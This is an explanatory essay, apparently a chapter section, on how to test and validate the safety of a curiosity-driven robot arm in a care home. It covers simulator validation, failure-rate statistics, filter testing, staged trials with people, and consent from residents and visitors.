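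Validating the arm is fairly straightforward. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a measure called offline replay error. Engineers record the commands and movements of the real arm, send the same commands to the simulated one, and calculate

E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²,

where s_sim and s_real are the simulated and real states at each of T moments. If the simulated gripper is 1, 2 and 3 cm out of place at three moments, E is about 4.7 cm², which corresponds to a typical error of about 2 cm. That would use up roughly a tenth of the filter's 0.20 m margin.

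The measuring equipment needs checking too. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* compared simulated and real paths and traced most of the growing error to a motion-capture system that was misaligned by about 3 degrees.

Thumm and colleagues tested their filter on recordings of six people. These tests show how the robot responds to a person's movements, but a recorded person cannot step back, grab the arm or become frightened when the robot does something that didn't happen during the recording.

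To validate simulated residents, researchers would need consent to record real residents living with the robot. They would build the model from some of the recordings and test its predictions on the rest, with separate checks for groups such as residents who have dementia or use walking frames. The model would have to reproduce not only how people walk on average but also the behavior that matters for safety, including how fast they approach the robot and how often they reach for its arm.

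Even then, researchers could not collect data on how frail people react to seriously dangerous movements without endangering them, and the recordings would cover only behaviour that the robot had already shown. If the robot invents a new way of approaching someone as it explores, developers have no evidence that the simulated residents react to it realistically. They could limit the robot to approaches that residents have already met, or use a filter that assumes people will make the most dangerous movement possible, up to a stated speed. Either would make the safety argument depend less on simulated people.

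### Rehearsing severe accidents

Despite these limits, simulation is the only acceptable place to stage many severe accidents involving people. Testers cannot ask a resident to fall onto a moving robot arm, for example. Choromanski and colleagues describe safety tests on real hardware as often infeasible, because setting up the scene can itself endanger people.

In a simulator, testers can repeat a resident's fall 10,000 times, changing one detail at a time, such as the height or angle. They might find that the robot's arm traps the resident's neck when the arm is in one posture. The designers could then fit a mechanical stop that rules out that posture. The stop would be worth fitting even if the simulator's estimate of how often residents fall were badly wrong.

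Simulated accidents can also improve the robot's training. *OopsieVerse* (2026) adds models of damage such as breakage, burning and spills to two widely used simulators. The researchers trained one policy on examples selected to avoid damage and another without this selection, then ran both on a real arm. The second policy often spilled water on a laptop or pushed a fragile bottle off a shelf, while the first behaved more safely. The researchers acknowledge that the damage models are approximations, and injury to a person is much harder to model than damage to a bottle.

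Testers can also use the worst simulated cases to choose real trials, and statistical methods to combine the simulated and real results. They could repeat the fall with the real arm and an instrumented dummy. The dummy would not reproduce a person's attempt to break the fall, but the test would show how hard the arm hits and whether it lets go.

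## Working out how much testing on real robots is needed

Suppose the designers of the care-home robot want no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours, where a dangerous failure is a movement that could injure someone and that nothing stops in time. A million hours is 114 years of continuous running, so a single robot would probably never have such a failure, but a thousand robots together would have one about every six weeks.

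### The rule of three

If dangerous failures happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λn). Testers who have seen none want to know how high λ could be before such a clean run became implausible. If they count anything below a 5% chance as implausible, the limit is where

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, if a robot runs for *n* hours with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* per hour. The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate above this bound would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests.

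A month's trial in the day room, at 12 hours a day, gives 360 hours. If no dangerous failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 120 hours, or one every ten days. Lowering the bound to one in a million hours requires three million hours without a dangerous failure, which 100 robots running day and night would complete in 1,250 days. However, only hours near people should count, and if residents use the day room for 10 hours a day, the same robots would need 3,000 days, or more than eight years. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours.

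Robotics research works on a much smaller scale. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a statistical method for comparing robot policies and uses what it calls large datasets, with over 4,500 runs on real hardware. At two minutes a run, that would be about 150 hours.

The robot also has to be much safer than its target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of dangerous failures is one in a million hours, it has a 5% chance of completing three million hours without one. If it is ten times safer than that, its chance is 74%. If it is ten times more dangerous, the test will produce about 30 dangerous failures, and this risk is a good reason not to run the test among residents.

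### What machine-safety standards require

Engineers already use failure rates of this size for machines. The standard ISO 13849 sorts safety functions into five performance levels, a to e, by their average number of dangerous failures per hour (Lundteigen, 2026, *Machine Safety*). A safety function is the whole chain from the sensor to the part that stops the machine. A failure is dangerous if the chain would not work when needed, whether or not anyone is hurt. The last two columns below come from applying the rule of three to the upper limit of each level.

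| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Clean hours needed | Time for 100 robots, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| b | 3 to 10 | 300,000 | 125 days |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 million | 417 days |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 3 million | 1,250 days |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 million | 34 years |

The designers' target is the upper limit of level d. Lundteigen assigns level d to a circular saw whose user can see the blade and has room to get away. The standard's method gives level e when a serious injury is possible, people are often exposed and they can hardly avoid the danger. These conditions may better describe the situation of frail residents beside a moving arm.

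Nobody runs a saw for three million hours to show that it meets level d. Engineers calculate the rate from data on the parts. In Lundteigen's example, a switch detects that someone has opened the saw's door, and a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) cuts the power. The data give the number of operations after which 10% of a tested batch has failed dangerously: 20 million for the switch and 2 million for the contactor. If someone opens the door every minute for 16 hours a day, each part operates 350,400 times a year. The contactor's mean time to a dangerous failure is then

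2,000,000 / (0.1 × 350,400) ≈ 57 years.

The switch's mean time to dangerous failure is 571 years. For the two together it is 52 years, or about 2.2 dangerous failures per million hours, before counting any self-checks that catch a fault early. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives a more exact calculation using Markov models, which follow a system as it moves between states such as "working" and "failed but nobody has noticed".

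This works because switches of the same type wear out in much the same way, but a learned policy's faults don't come from wear. If a policy has learned to pull at blankets, every copy will do the same, and no table of component data gives the rate. Lundteigen treats such faults, including software errors, separately from random breakdowns. For the care-home robot, component data can therefore support claims about the relays and brakes, but not about the policy or the software that recognises people.

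### Why task success is no substitute

Developers more often publish a success rate. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model had sorted metal brackets with 96% success on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept. The result is impressive for a humanoid on a working production line, but it provides almost no evidence about safety.

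The Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google did not disclose the number of trials. This makes it hard to judge how reliable the robot is. If it succeeded in 24 trials out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to 99.9%. If it succeeded in 960 out of 1,000, the range is about 95% to 97%.

Even an exact success rate would not help much, because it counts a dropped bracket and a bracket flung at someone's head as the same failure. A robot that makes 100 attempts an hour and fails at four of them can meet the target of one dangerous failure in a million hours only if no more than one in four million of those failures is dangerous. The success rate also misses any harm done during successful attempts. And while the care-home robot is exploring, it has no success rate because it has no assigned task.

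### When the policy changes during the test

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. That is reasonable for a frozen policy but not for a robot that keeps learning, because each update replaces the policy being tested.

Suppose 100 robots share one policy, which changes every night. Each version runs for 2,400 robot-hours, so a day without failures puts an upper bound of one failure per 800 hours on its failure rate. If each robot learns separately, each version runs for only 24 hours, and the bound is one failure per 8 hours. Testing for more days doesn't tighten these bounds, because each day tests a different policy.

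The total hours from all the versions would describe only the average of policies that the robots no longer use. To say anything about tomorrow's policy, the testers have to assume that tomorrow's update will be like the earlier ones. They can then apply the rule of three to the updates. If 1,250 nightly updates have produced no bad version, the chance that the next one is bad is at most about 3/1,250, or 1 in 417. A bad version could still turn up about every 14 months. The test counts a version as bad only if it is dangerous enough for a problem to appear within a day, so it could miss many versions that fall far short of the target.

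The assumption is also doubtful because the clean record of earlier versions is weak evidence of what the robot will do with a new skill, such as opening lids.

### Testing the fixed filter

The safety filter's test results remain valid when the policy changes, because the filter stays the same. Testers can also force a demand (an occasion when the filter has to act to prevent a dangerous movement) instead of waiting for one to occur.

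Suppose the learner makes two such demands an hour, and every demand that the filter fails to meet counts as a dangerous failure. With the same target as before, the filter may fail at most

(1 per 1,000,000 hours) / (2 demands per hour) = 1 in 2,000,000 demands.

By the rule of three, the testers need six million demands in a row without a failure. A test rig could consist of a copy of the arm, with its sensors and filter, facing a dummy that moves on a rail. If each rig forces a demand every 5 s, it completes 17,280 a day, and 20 rigs complete six million in about 17 days, compared with 1,250 days with 100 robots. Testing this way also exposes nobody to danger, but it rests on several assumptions, not all of them easy to meet.

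Most importantly, the forced demands must resemble those the learner will make. Suppose the rigs use only uncovered dummies, but in 1% of real demands the person is under a blanket, and the filter misses one in 1,000 of those people. It then fails in one real demand out of 100,000, which is 20 times the permitted rate, and the six million failure-free demands would not have revealed this. If the rigs leave out a situation in which the filter always fails, that situation must make up fewer than one in two million real demands for the filter to stay within the permitted rate.

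A robot that keeps learning makes the problem worse because it can change the mix of demands. If it becomes interested in blankets, for example, it will meet more people under blankets. Testers can deal with this by dividing demands into categories, such as uncovered people, people under blankets and people partly behind furniture, and requiring the filter to meet the full target in each. The overall failure rate is an average of the category rates, so it cannot exceed the worst of them, whatever the mix. Testing ten categories on the same 20 rigs would take 174 days, or about 307 days for 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once. This method still depends on the testers having thought of all the categories.

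The rate of two demands an hour is also an assumption. In Pandya and Liu's simulation, a robot that sought out uncertainty triggered its safety controller about 22 times as often as one that avoided it. If the care-home robot made 20 demands an hour, its filter could be allowed to fail only once in 20 million demands, and the test would need 60 million demands. The care home should count real demands after the robot arrives and treat a rate higher than assumed as a reason to stop relying on the test result.

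Speeding up the test also distorts the wear on the hardware. Each rig would make 300,000 stops, as many as a robot running continuously in the day room would make in about 17 years, so its brakes might overheat or wear out before the test ended. Yet the test would last only 17 days, which is too short for several years' dust to settle on a sensor or for some software faults to appear. For example, a 32-bit timer that counts milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days, so the test would miss any fault this caused. The testers could run most of the demands on the sensors and software alone, make fewer full stops, and use component data to estimate how the brakes age.

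Finally, each rig needs a way to measure the distance to the dummy independently of the filter's sensor, to check whether each stop came in time. If the same sensor guides the filter and scores the test, a dummy that it fails to detect will not count as a failure. Even a perfect result would cover only dangers that the filter is designed to stop, not misplaced walking frames or swapped cups.

### Combining real and simulated trials

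Some events the designers need to know about are common enough to measure directly, such as how often the robot spills a drink or blocks a doorway. Testers can use simulation to reduce the number of real trials needed for these, even though simulators are sometimes misleading, provided that they run some of the same trials both in simulation and on the real robot.

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that corrects a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of accurate measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots under the name SureSim. Testers draw situations at random from those the robot is likely to meet. They run *n* of them both on the real robot and in a simulated copy of the scene, and *N* more in simulation only. One form of the estimate is

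μ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ,

where Y is a real result and f a simulated one. The second sum is the simulator's average over the extra trials, and the first corrects it by the average difference between reality and simulation in the paired trials. Suppose the simulated robot spills a drink in 4% of 10,000 extra trials. In 200 paired trials, the real robot spills in 7% and the simulated one in 5%. The estimate is 4% + 2% = 6%. A simulator that is always too optimistic does no harm here, because the correction removes the bias. What matters is how well it predicts the differences between one trial and another.

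The relevant measure is ρ, the correlation between the real and simulated results of the same trial. This is different from the correlation between the average scores of different policies, which is what most studies of simulators report. Suppose the real and simulated results both have variance σ². With *n* real trials alone, the variance of the estimated average is σ²/n. With paired trials and so many extra simulations that their own error is negligible, it is

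2(1 − ρ)σ²/n.

At ρ = 0.8 this comes to 0.4σ²/n, so 100 paired trials give the same precision as 250 ordinary ones. Testers can do slightly better by giving the simulated results less weight. Multiplying every f by 0.8 reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²)σ²/n, or 0.36σ²/n, which makes 100 paired trials equivalent to about 278 ordinary ones. The weighting matters more when the simulator is poor. At ρ = 0.4, 100 paired trials are equivalent to 119 ordinary ones with the best weight but only 83 without it, which is worse than ignoring the simulator.

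In practice, the savings have been smaller. Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made simulated copies of the objects from photographs. They used 60 paired trials at a time and added 700 to 2,100 simulated trials. They scored each trial from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success.

| What they tested | Average real score | Correlation | Real trials saved |
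|---|---|---|---|
| A policy trained on one object, tested on many | 0.25 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| A general-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same policy, the three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | None |

A saving of 25% means that 60 paired trials gave as much information as about 80 ordinary ones. The variance formula predicts about 115. Much of the difference arises because SureSim is more cautious. Its ranges are valid for any number of trials, whereas the formula describes what happens with many. The researchers also tried a weighted method meant to give narrower ranges, but in their tests those ranges could miss the true average more often than they should, and adding simulations sometimes made this worse.

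The method also assumes that the extra simulated trials come from the same range of situations as the real ones, but the researchers had no simulated copies of thousands of real objects, so they took the extra objects from existing collections. In the second row of the table, the simulated arm averaged 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. That 0.05 difference lowers the estimate to about 0.78, compared with an average of 0.83 from the real trials alone. A care home would make the same mistake if it ran paired trials with its own cups and then added thousands of simulated trials with cups from a catalogue.

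### Why the gain vanishes for rare accidents

In the last row of the table, the arm succeeded almost everywhere, so the simulator had little variation to predict. The difference between real and simulated results had about twice the variance of the real results alone, so adding simulation would have made the estimate worse.

A robot that seldom hurts anyone is a more extreme case. Suppose the testers run 100 paired trials and see no accident in reality or simulation. The correction is then zero, but by the rule of three, 100 trials without a disagreement show only that reality and simulation differ in fewer than about 3% of trials. A billion extra simulated trials would not lower that bound. To lower it to one in a million, the testers would need three million paired trials, the same number of real trials they would have needed without a simulator.

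A high correlation is also much harder to achieve for accidents. When accidents are equally rare in both versions, ρ is roughly the share of real accidents that also happen in the simulated copy of the same trial. To reach 0.8, the simulator would have to reproduce four out of five real accidents in the matching trials, without adding false ones. Nobody could check this without records of real accidents. Even if the full gain at 0.8 applied, it would only shorten the test with 100 robots from 1,250 days to 450.

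*X4Val* (2026) extends this kind of method to cases where the real and simulated trials don't match, including when the real data come from earlier versions of the policy. It trains a neural network to predict the real results and uses the predictions to reduce the variance of the estimate. This could help with a robot that keeps learning, since last week's trials might improve an estimate of how often this week's policy spills drinks. It is unlikely to help with a kind of accident that no earlier version has had, because the network would have no examples to learn from.

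### Searching for failures

Most of the time in random testing goes to situations where failure is unlikely. In adversarial testing, testers try to make the robot fail, and use the result of each trial to choose a more dangerous one. For the care-home filter, they could measure the gap between the arm and the dummy after each stop, and keep changing the conditions to make the gap smaller.

Suppose the filter fails at only one of the 1,000 combinations of ten arm speeds, ten loads and ten directions of approach. Random testing needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of hitting that combination. If the gap shrinks steadily as each variable approaches its worst value, testers can vary one at a time and find the failure in 30 trials. But some failures give no warning. If the sensor cannot detect one particular shiny blanket, the gap looks normal with every other blanket, so testers cannot use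 it to find the failure.

Testers can also decide where to look for failures before running the robot. Badithela and colleagues describe predictive red teaming, which estimates whether a policy will succeed in changed surroundings without running it there. The method ranked the changes from least to most harmful to performance, and its ranking closely matched results from real robots. They also suggest focusing real trials on situations where simulation and reality differ most, but leave this for future work.

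The most useful way to test the filter on a robot that keeps learning may be to train another policy to defeat it. The designers could train this policy in simulation, rewarding it for getting past the filter, then replay its most successful commands on the rigs. Nobody knows what the care-home robot will have learned in a year, but if a policy trained to defeat the filter fails, a robot driven by curiosity is less likely to defeat it by accident. This test provides good evidence about the filter's logic but weaker evidence about the sensors, because the policy can exploit only the weaknesses that its simulator contains.

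Adversarial testing does not give a failure rate, because the testers don't choose the trials at random. If half of the trials fail, that reflects how well the testers searched, and if none fail, the rule of three doesn't apply. Importance sampling can recover a rate when the testers know how much more common a dangerous condition is in the tests than in use. Suppose the day-room floor is wet on 1% of afternoons but in half of the tests. Each failure on a wet floor then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. If five tests in 1,000 fail, all on wet floors, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.02 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. Random testing would take about 10,000 trials, on average, to produce one failure.

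Badithela and colleagues cite the use of this technique in simulated tests of self-driving cars, and warn that the result is biased if the simulator's mix of situations differs from the real one. The staff can find out fairly easily how often they mop the floor, but it is much harder to establish how often a resident will grab the arm to steady herself.

It makes sense to search for failures before starting the count of six million demands. If a search finds a failure after four million clean demands and the engineers change the filter to fix it, the count goes back to zero, because those four million demands tested the old version. The testers can also add each failure they find to the categories of demand on the rigs, so that they test every later version of the filter against it.

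## Introducing the robot to people in stages

Even thorough tests on rigs can miss mistakes, so staged trials start with people who can easily get out of the robot's way and leave frail residents until last. Most mistakes should then come to light where they do the least harm.

A curious robot's behaviour changes more from stage to stage than an ordinary robot's. A robot that only delivers cups does much the same thing in an empty room as in a full one. The care-home robot may spend weeks in an empty room practising with cushions, then abandon them as soon as somebody walks in. Testers know its behaviour least well at the start of each stage, so it needs a lower speed limit and extra staff for the first few hours.

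### Why some misalignment may have to be acceptable

Van Lier and colleagues, some of whom build open-ended learning robots, propose a sequence for introducing such robots into society. They start from the view that robots cannot be fully aligned with human values and will therefore sometimes do things people don't want.

They consider two ways to attempt full alignment. One is to build a robot that is a moral agent, able to tell right from wrong and choose between them. That might require something like consciousness, which has no agreed explanation, and the robot's values might still differ from ours. The other is to give the robot a set of values to follow. Someone then needs the authority to choose the values, and has to decide between a short, vague list and a long one that contradicts itself, then update the list as values change. Engineers also have to encode the values with all their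 exceptions. In a day room, a daughter may want the robot to pick up her father's glasses as soon as he drops them, while he would rather do it himself.

These difficulties don't prove that full alignment is impossible, especially for a robot with a narrow job, but the argument requires only that designers cannot count on it. Van Lier and colleagues add that even a closely aligned robot can learn something unacceptable. For example, a robot that behaves as everyone wishes for 999 days and pulls a resident over on the thousandth is closely aligned by most measures.

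They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall, so the designer limits the height of the fall and softens the ground. Similarly, they call misalignment acceptable when the residual risk meets three conditions:

- It is limited, meaning that there are credible limits to the harm the robot can do. Small harms count together. If the robot startles each of 12 residents once a week, that makes 624 frights a year.
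- It is justified, which depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. Residents may put up with a robot only because they have nowhere else to sit.
- The assessment is open to revision. Their example is playground equipment that has begun to burn children as summers get hotter.

### Four stages, with organisations before homes

Van Lier and colleagues treat the introduction of such robots as a social experiment that people should run in small, documented steps and be able to stop. They divide it into four stages.

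In system alignment, developers make the robot robust and test it. They also match its appearance to its abilities, because people judge what a robot can do from how it looks. They might remove eyes that cannot see, or stop calling the robot a "friend". If a mismatch is unavoidable, they demonstrate it to people. For example, a humanoid whose joints bend further than a person's can stand up in ways that nobody nearby would expect.

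In context alignment, a group of experts decides whether the robot suits a particular place and role. The group lists what could go wrong there, and can accept the remaining risk, reject the robot or ask for changes to it. The group can also ask for changes to the place, but only if the robot is the best option for a role worth having. Putting lids on the cups would probably pass this test, but moving the armchairs apart to let the robot through would probably fail because residents could no longer talk to each other.

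Normative alignment takes place in an organisation, such as a museum or hospital. The people there use controlled trial and error to decide which learned behaviours to allow. Their decisions form an "authorized envelope" that limits what the robot may learn later. The robot enters private settings only after this stage, for individual alignment with one user.

The robot goes into organisations before private homes because organisations have identifiable stakeholders, established rules and several people who can intervene. Behaviour that suits one person but harms others is also more likely to be noticed there, whereas in a private home the only person present may be the one who likes it.

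A care home doesn't fit this rule neatly because it is both an organisation and the place where residents live. It has staff and procedures, but unlike museum visitors, residents who dislike the robot often cannot leave. It would fit the rule better to try the robot first in a staff canteen or museum café, then in the day room, and last in a resident's own room.

The envelope is also limited by what the robot encountered in the organisation. A museum café has no drawers full of tablets, so a list of forbidden behaviours drawn up there will not cover them. For frail residents, a list of permitted behaviours is safer because it will exclude such drawers, although it will also exclude most of what a curious robot might usefully learn at home.

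### Who decides, and how much risk is "limited"

The expert group could include practitioners, regulators, social scientists, ethicists and other stakeholders. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages and which laws would require them. The group works from the developer's documents, so it may never learn of a failure that the developer leaves out. For the care-home robot, the group should include a resident, a relative and a night carer, and at least one engineer with no stake in the robot who can inspect the raw test data.

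They give no numbers for "limited" either. If the trials suggested one bruise in every 1,000 hours, a robot used 10 hours a day would cause three or four bruises a year. One assessor may compare this with the bruises residents get from the furniture, while another may point out that nobody needs the robot to explore at all. Both can claim to be applying the test. The group can reduce such disagreements by setting a maximum rate for each kind of harm before it sees any results.

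The condition about justification is more useful as it stands, because it reveals a problem specific to exploring robots. A resident who takes a risk when the robot fetches a drink also gets the benefit, but when the robot explores, residents take the risk now for skills it may use later, possibly in other care homes that bought the same model. A group that took the condition seriously might allow exploration only when the room is empty.

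### Whether a robot is like an animal

The framework relies heavily on a comparison with animals, which van Lier and colleagues describe as unpredictable in a predictable way. They suggest rules for private robots modelled on those for pets. Anyone may keep a hamster, but some animals require a licence or training. Authorities can remove a dangerous dog or revoke its owner's licence, and a team could likewise disable a robot and take it away. Insurance would compensate people harmed by the robot.

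The comparison with dogs works well for physical limits but less well for behaviour. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and can usually tell a playful one from a frightened one, whereas a robot arm gives no warning before it moves unless somebody designs one.

Removing a single robot also achieves less than removing a dog that bites. The dog has its own history, so other dogs don't necessarily share its habit. If 500 robots share a policy that has learned to pull at blankets, removing one leaves 499 that do the same, so the authorities would need the power to stop them all.

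### What happened when people met curious machines

Only a few studies have tested intrinsically motivated machines with people, and most of these machines were too weak or restricted to do much harm.

In *Interacting with Curious Agents*, Chan, Gorbet and colleagues (2016) invited ten adults, one at a time, to spend 20 minutes with a sculpture of lights, vibrating fronds and moving fins. For half the time it followed a designer's script, and for the other half it chose its movements to earn a reward for learning progress. Participants' interest varied widely. The clearest difference was in the second halves of the sessions, when interest averaged 6.0 for the script and 4.4 for the curious version, but even this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068). Some people found the curious behaviour random or unresponsive. One participant started taking the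 sculpture apart to see how its behaviour would change.

Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, used a Sphero BB8, a 168 g toy robot shaped like a ball with a small head. Its intrinsic reward was predictive information, the amount that its past sensor readings reveal about its future ones. In the simplest form,

I = H(Sₜ) − H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁).

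The first term measures how varied the readings are, and the second measures how uncertain the next reading is given the last one. If a sensor gives four readings equally often, the first term is 2 bits. If the last reading narrows the next to two equally likely values, the second term is 1 bit, so the predictive information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The score is zero both for a robot that sits still, because its readings don't vary, and for one that receives pure noise, because its last reading doesn't help predict the next.

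In this pilot, 16 people kept the robot from rolling off the open side of a table. The researchers had made it adapt fast enough to escape from a pit within 20 seconds. They concluded that adapting this fast made it too unpredictable, and some participants preferred a version that had stopped learning. None of the questionnaire results was statistically significant.

For the main study in *Human perception of intrinsically motivated autonomy in human-robot interaction*, Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2022) put a rim round the table and recruited 24 people, mostly university staff and students. Each person spent about five minutes with a robot that kept adapting and five with one that reacted to its sensors but no longer learned, in random order. They could nudge or block the robot with a 50 cm wand, and their task was to work out whether the two versions behaved differently. They then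 rated each version on standard questionnaires.

Participants rated the adapting robot about 0.8 points higher for warmth on a seven-point scale (p = 0.007) and found it more likeable, but no more competent. Unlike the other robot, it could also reverse and wobble, so its movement may explain part of the difference. A later experiment in Scheunemann's thesis, *Autonomous and Intrinsically Motivated Robots for Sustained Human-Robot Interaction*, compared the adapting robot with a version that people could hardly tell apart from it, and they still rated the adapting robot warmer.

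These studies provide almost no evidence about physical safety. At 1 m/s, a 168 g robot has 0.08 J of kinetic energy, about a sixtieth of what the care-home arm has at the same speed, and less than the 0.11 J limit for a blow to the face. The 2022 questionnaire included a scale for perceived safety, but the researchers dropped it because the answers were so inconsistent. The warmth result may even be a reason for caution, because people tend to trust those they see as warm. A resident may come closer to a robot that seems friendly, although its reward has nothing to do with kindness.

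*Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* used a much larger robot, Pepper, a wheeled humanoid about 1.2 m tall that weighs about 28 kg. It could wait, look towards a person, wave, or offer a handshake. Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues trained it on 13,938 interactions they had recorded over 14 days in cafeterias, common rooms and reception areas. After each action, a network predicted whether there would be a handshake, eye contact or a smile. The robot earned 1 point if all three predictions were right, lost 0.1 if all were wrong, and otherwise got nothing.

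They then tested it in public for about two hours. About 51% of its offered handshakes succeeded, compared with 17% when it chose actions at random and 48% for an earlier version rewarded directly for handshakes. When they increased the penalty for wrong predictions, the robot mostly waited, because people who are left alone are easy to predict. It also had no memory of whom it had greeted, so it kept offering handshakes to the same people until they stopped responding.

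Qureshi and colleagues measured how appropriate the robot's choices were, not how hard it gripped. The robot's safety depended mainly on the four movements engineers had designed beforehand. In one, the hand closed on whatever touched its sensor. That is probably harmless with a student in a cafeteria, but a resident might touch the sensor with a bruised wrist or the walking stick she is leaning on. The study supports letting a curious robot choose among a few movements that engineers have already tested, which is much less risky than letting it invent its own.

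Later, larger trials with people used other kinds of robot. *Spatially-Distributed Interactive Behaviour Generation for Architecture-Scale Systems Based on Reinforcement Learning* describes a learning installation at the Royal Ontario Museum that visitors could approach freely from June to October 2018. Its reward was visitor engagement, not an intrinsic signal. *RESONATE* (2026) tested how service robots move among people in 320 runs, using motion capture and participants' ratings. Neither study shows how a strong, intrinsically motivated robot arm would behave beside a frail person.

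### Six trials for the care-home robot

Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, found no standard practice for putting robots in public places. They listed 48 topics, drawn from their own experience and interviews with six other researchers, and recommend repeated tests in the laboratory and on site. The trials below apply this principle to the care-home robot. The first two are part of van Lier and colleagues' system alignment. Their expert group would meet before the third trial and again before the fifth.

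| Trial | What testers measure | What permits the next trial | What sends the robot back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, nobody present | Stopping time and distance with every permitted load; everything it does with the objects | Every stop within 0.4 s and 0.25 m of the signal; no new kind of hazard for two weeks | A slower or longer stop; an object thrown or dropped where someone might sit |
| Instrumented dummies | Force and energy of each contact; detection of dummies under blankets or leaning forward | Every contact below limits chosen for frail people; filter tests complete | A contact above a limit; an undetected dummy |
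| Trained staff | Near misses; behaviour that staff did not expect | Four weeks with no injury and few surprises | An injury; a hazard missing from the hazard list |
| Informed volunteers, including older people | Distances, falls and near-falls, comfort; what people do to the robot | All planned situations complete; every volunteer able to avoid or stop the robot | A fall or near-fall; a volunteer who could not get away |
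| Supervised day room | Near misses per hour near residents; distress; blocked routes; misplaced walking frames | Three months within the limits set beforehand; agreement of the expert group | An injury; too many near misses; repeated distress in one resident |
| A resident's own room | The same, and how soon help arrives | Continued use, with regular reviews | An injury; late help; behaviour outside the permitted list |

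The lengths of the trial periods are set by judgement, and none is long enough to show that serious accidents are rare. That evidence has to come from the filter tests described earlier. The trials are meant to find problems that nobody thought to test for on the rigs.

A dummy is a poor test of a robot driven by curiosity. Once the robot has seen the dummy from every side, a novelty reward directs the arm elsewhere, so a week without contact may show only that the dummy is no longer novel. Testers need to change the dummy's clothes, posture and movements, and to replay commands that bring the arm close to it.

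In the trial with staff, testers can measure whether the robot is "unpredictable in a predictable manner". Before each session, the staff write down what they think the robot might do, then count the behaviours that nobody listed. If the count falls from ten a week to one, the staff are learning to anticipate the robot, but it may also have run out of new things to do in that room. The count should therefore start again when the trial moves elsewhere.

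Volunteers can act out awkward situations. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) used eight, ranging from a person passing a robot in a corridor to a "curious person" who follows it and blocks its way. The care-home trial would add a volunteer who grabs the robot's arm for support, wearing a harness in case of a fall, and one who takes an object out of its gripper.

A robot that fails should go back to the earliest trial that could have revealed the fault. For example, if the filter misses a resident under a blanket, the robot returns to the trials with dummies. Sending it back is not enough if it keeps learning, because it brings the habits it has picked up. The testers should save a copy of the policy before each trial. After a failure, they should either restore that copy or show that retraining has removed the habit. They also need to keep learning switched off during a trial if they want the result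 to apply to a particular policy.

### Consent when nobody can describe the behaviour

Researchers normally ask people to consent to a procedure that can be described in advance. An ethics committee approved *RESONATE*, for example, and every participant gave written consent. Researchers can't say exactly what an exploring robot will do, but they can describe its limits. The consent form can state how far the arm reaches, how fast it moves, what it may pick up, what it records and how to make it stop. It should also list the most surprising things the robot has done so far and say that it may do others. If a new kind of behaviour appears, participants should have a chance to reconsider taking part.

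The committee can approve the trial in the same way, by judging the worst thing the robot could do within its limits and requiring the researchers to report any behaviour outside the approved description.

Chan and colleagues did not tell participants that the sculpture's behaviour would change, because knowing this might have influenced their answers. This was reasonable for healthy adults who could leave at any time during a 20-minute session. Researchers running a safety trial in a care home have no comparable reason to withhold this information from residents.

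### Residents with dementia and visitors who never agreed

A resident with dementia may understand the robot on a good morning and forget it by lunchtime, so signing a consent form once is not enough. *RESONATE* followed the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research. The Declaration requires researchers to ask the legal representative of anyone who cannot consent, to seek that person's own agreement where possible, and to respect a refusal. If the research is unlikely to benefit that person, it must aim to help people in the same position, carry minimal risk and burden, and be impossible to do with people who can consent. These conditions are a good reason to finish the volunteer trial before any resident who cannot consent meets the robot.

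A person receiving care may refuse without words, by turning away, pushing at the robot's arm or leaving the room. These reactions can earn a curious robot more reward, so a carer who knows the person should decide what counts as a refusal, and the robot should leave when the carer says so.

Researchers usually handle bystanders' consent by posting a notice. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes five days of trials in a campus café, where a hidden operator controlled a slow robot that touched nobody. Flyers at every entrance announced the research and the filming, and the researchers treated entering as consent. People could later ask the researchers to delete their data.

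A customer can avoid the robot by going to another café, but a resident has only one day room, and a son visiting his dying mother will not turn back because of a flyer about a robot. Running the robot only when everyone agrees would respect them all, but it might seldom run. If each of 12 people independently has a 10% chance of objecting on a given afternoon, nobody objects on only 28% of afternoons (0.9¹²). Fixed robot-free hours and a second sitting room would give people a real choice, and staff can park the robot when a visitor objects.

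Deleting data is also harder with a learning robot. Staff can erase a recording of a visitor, but the policy may already have changed because of it. The simplest remedy is to keep recordings of bystanders out of the learning data until they agree. Otherwise, the developers may have to return to an older policy and repeat the training without that recording.

### Recording near misses

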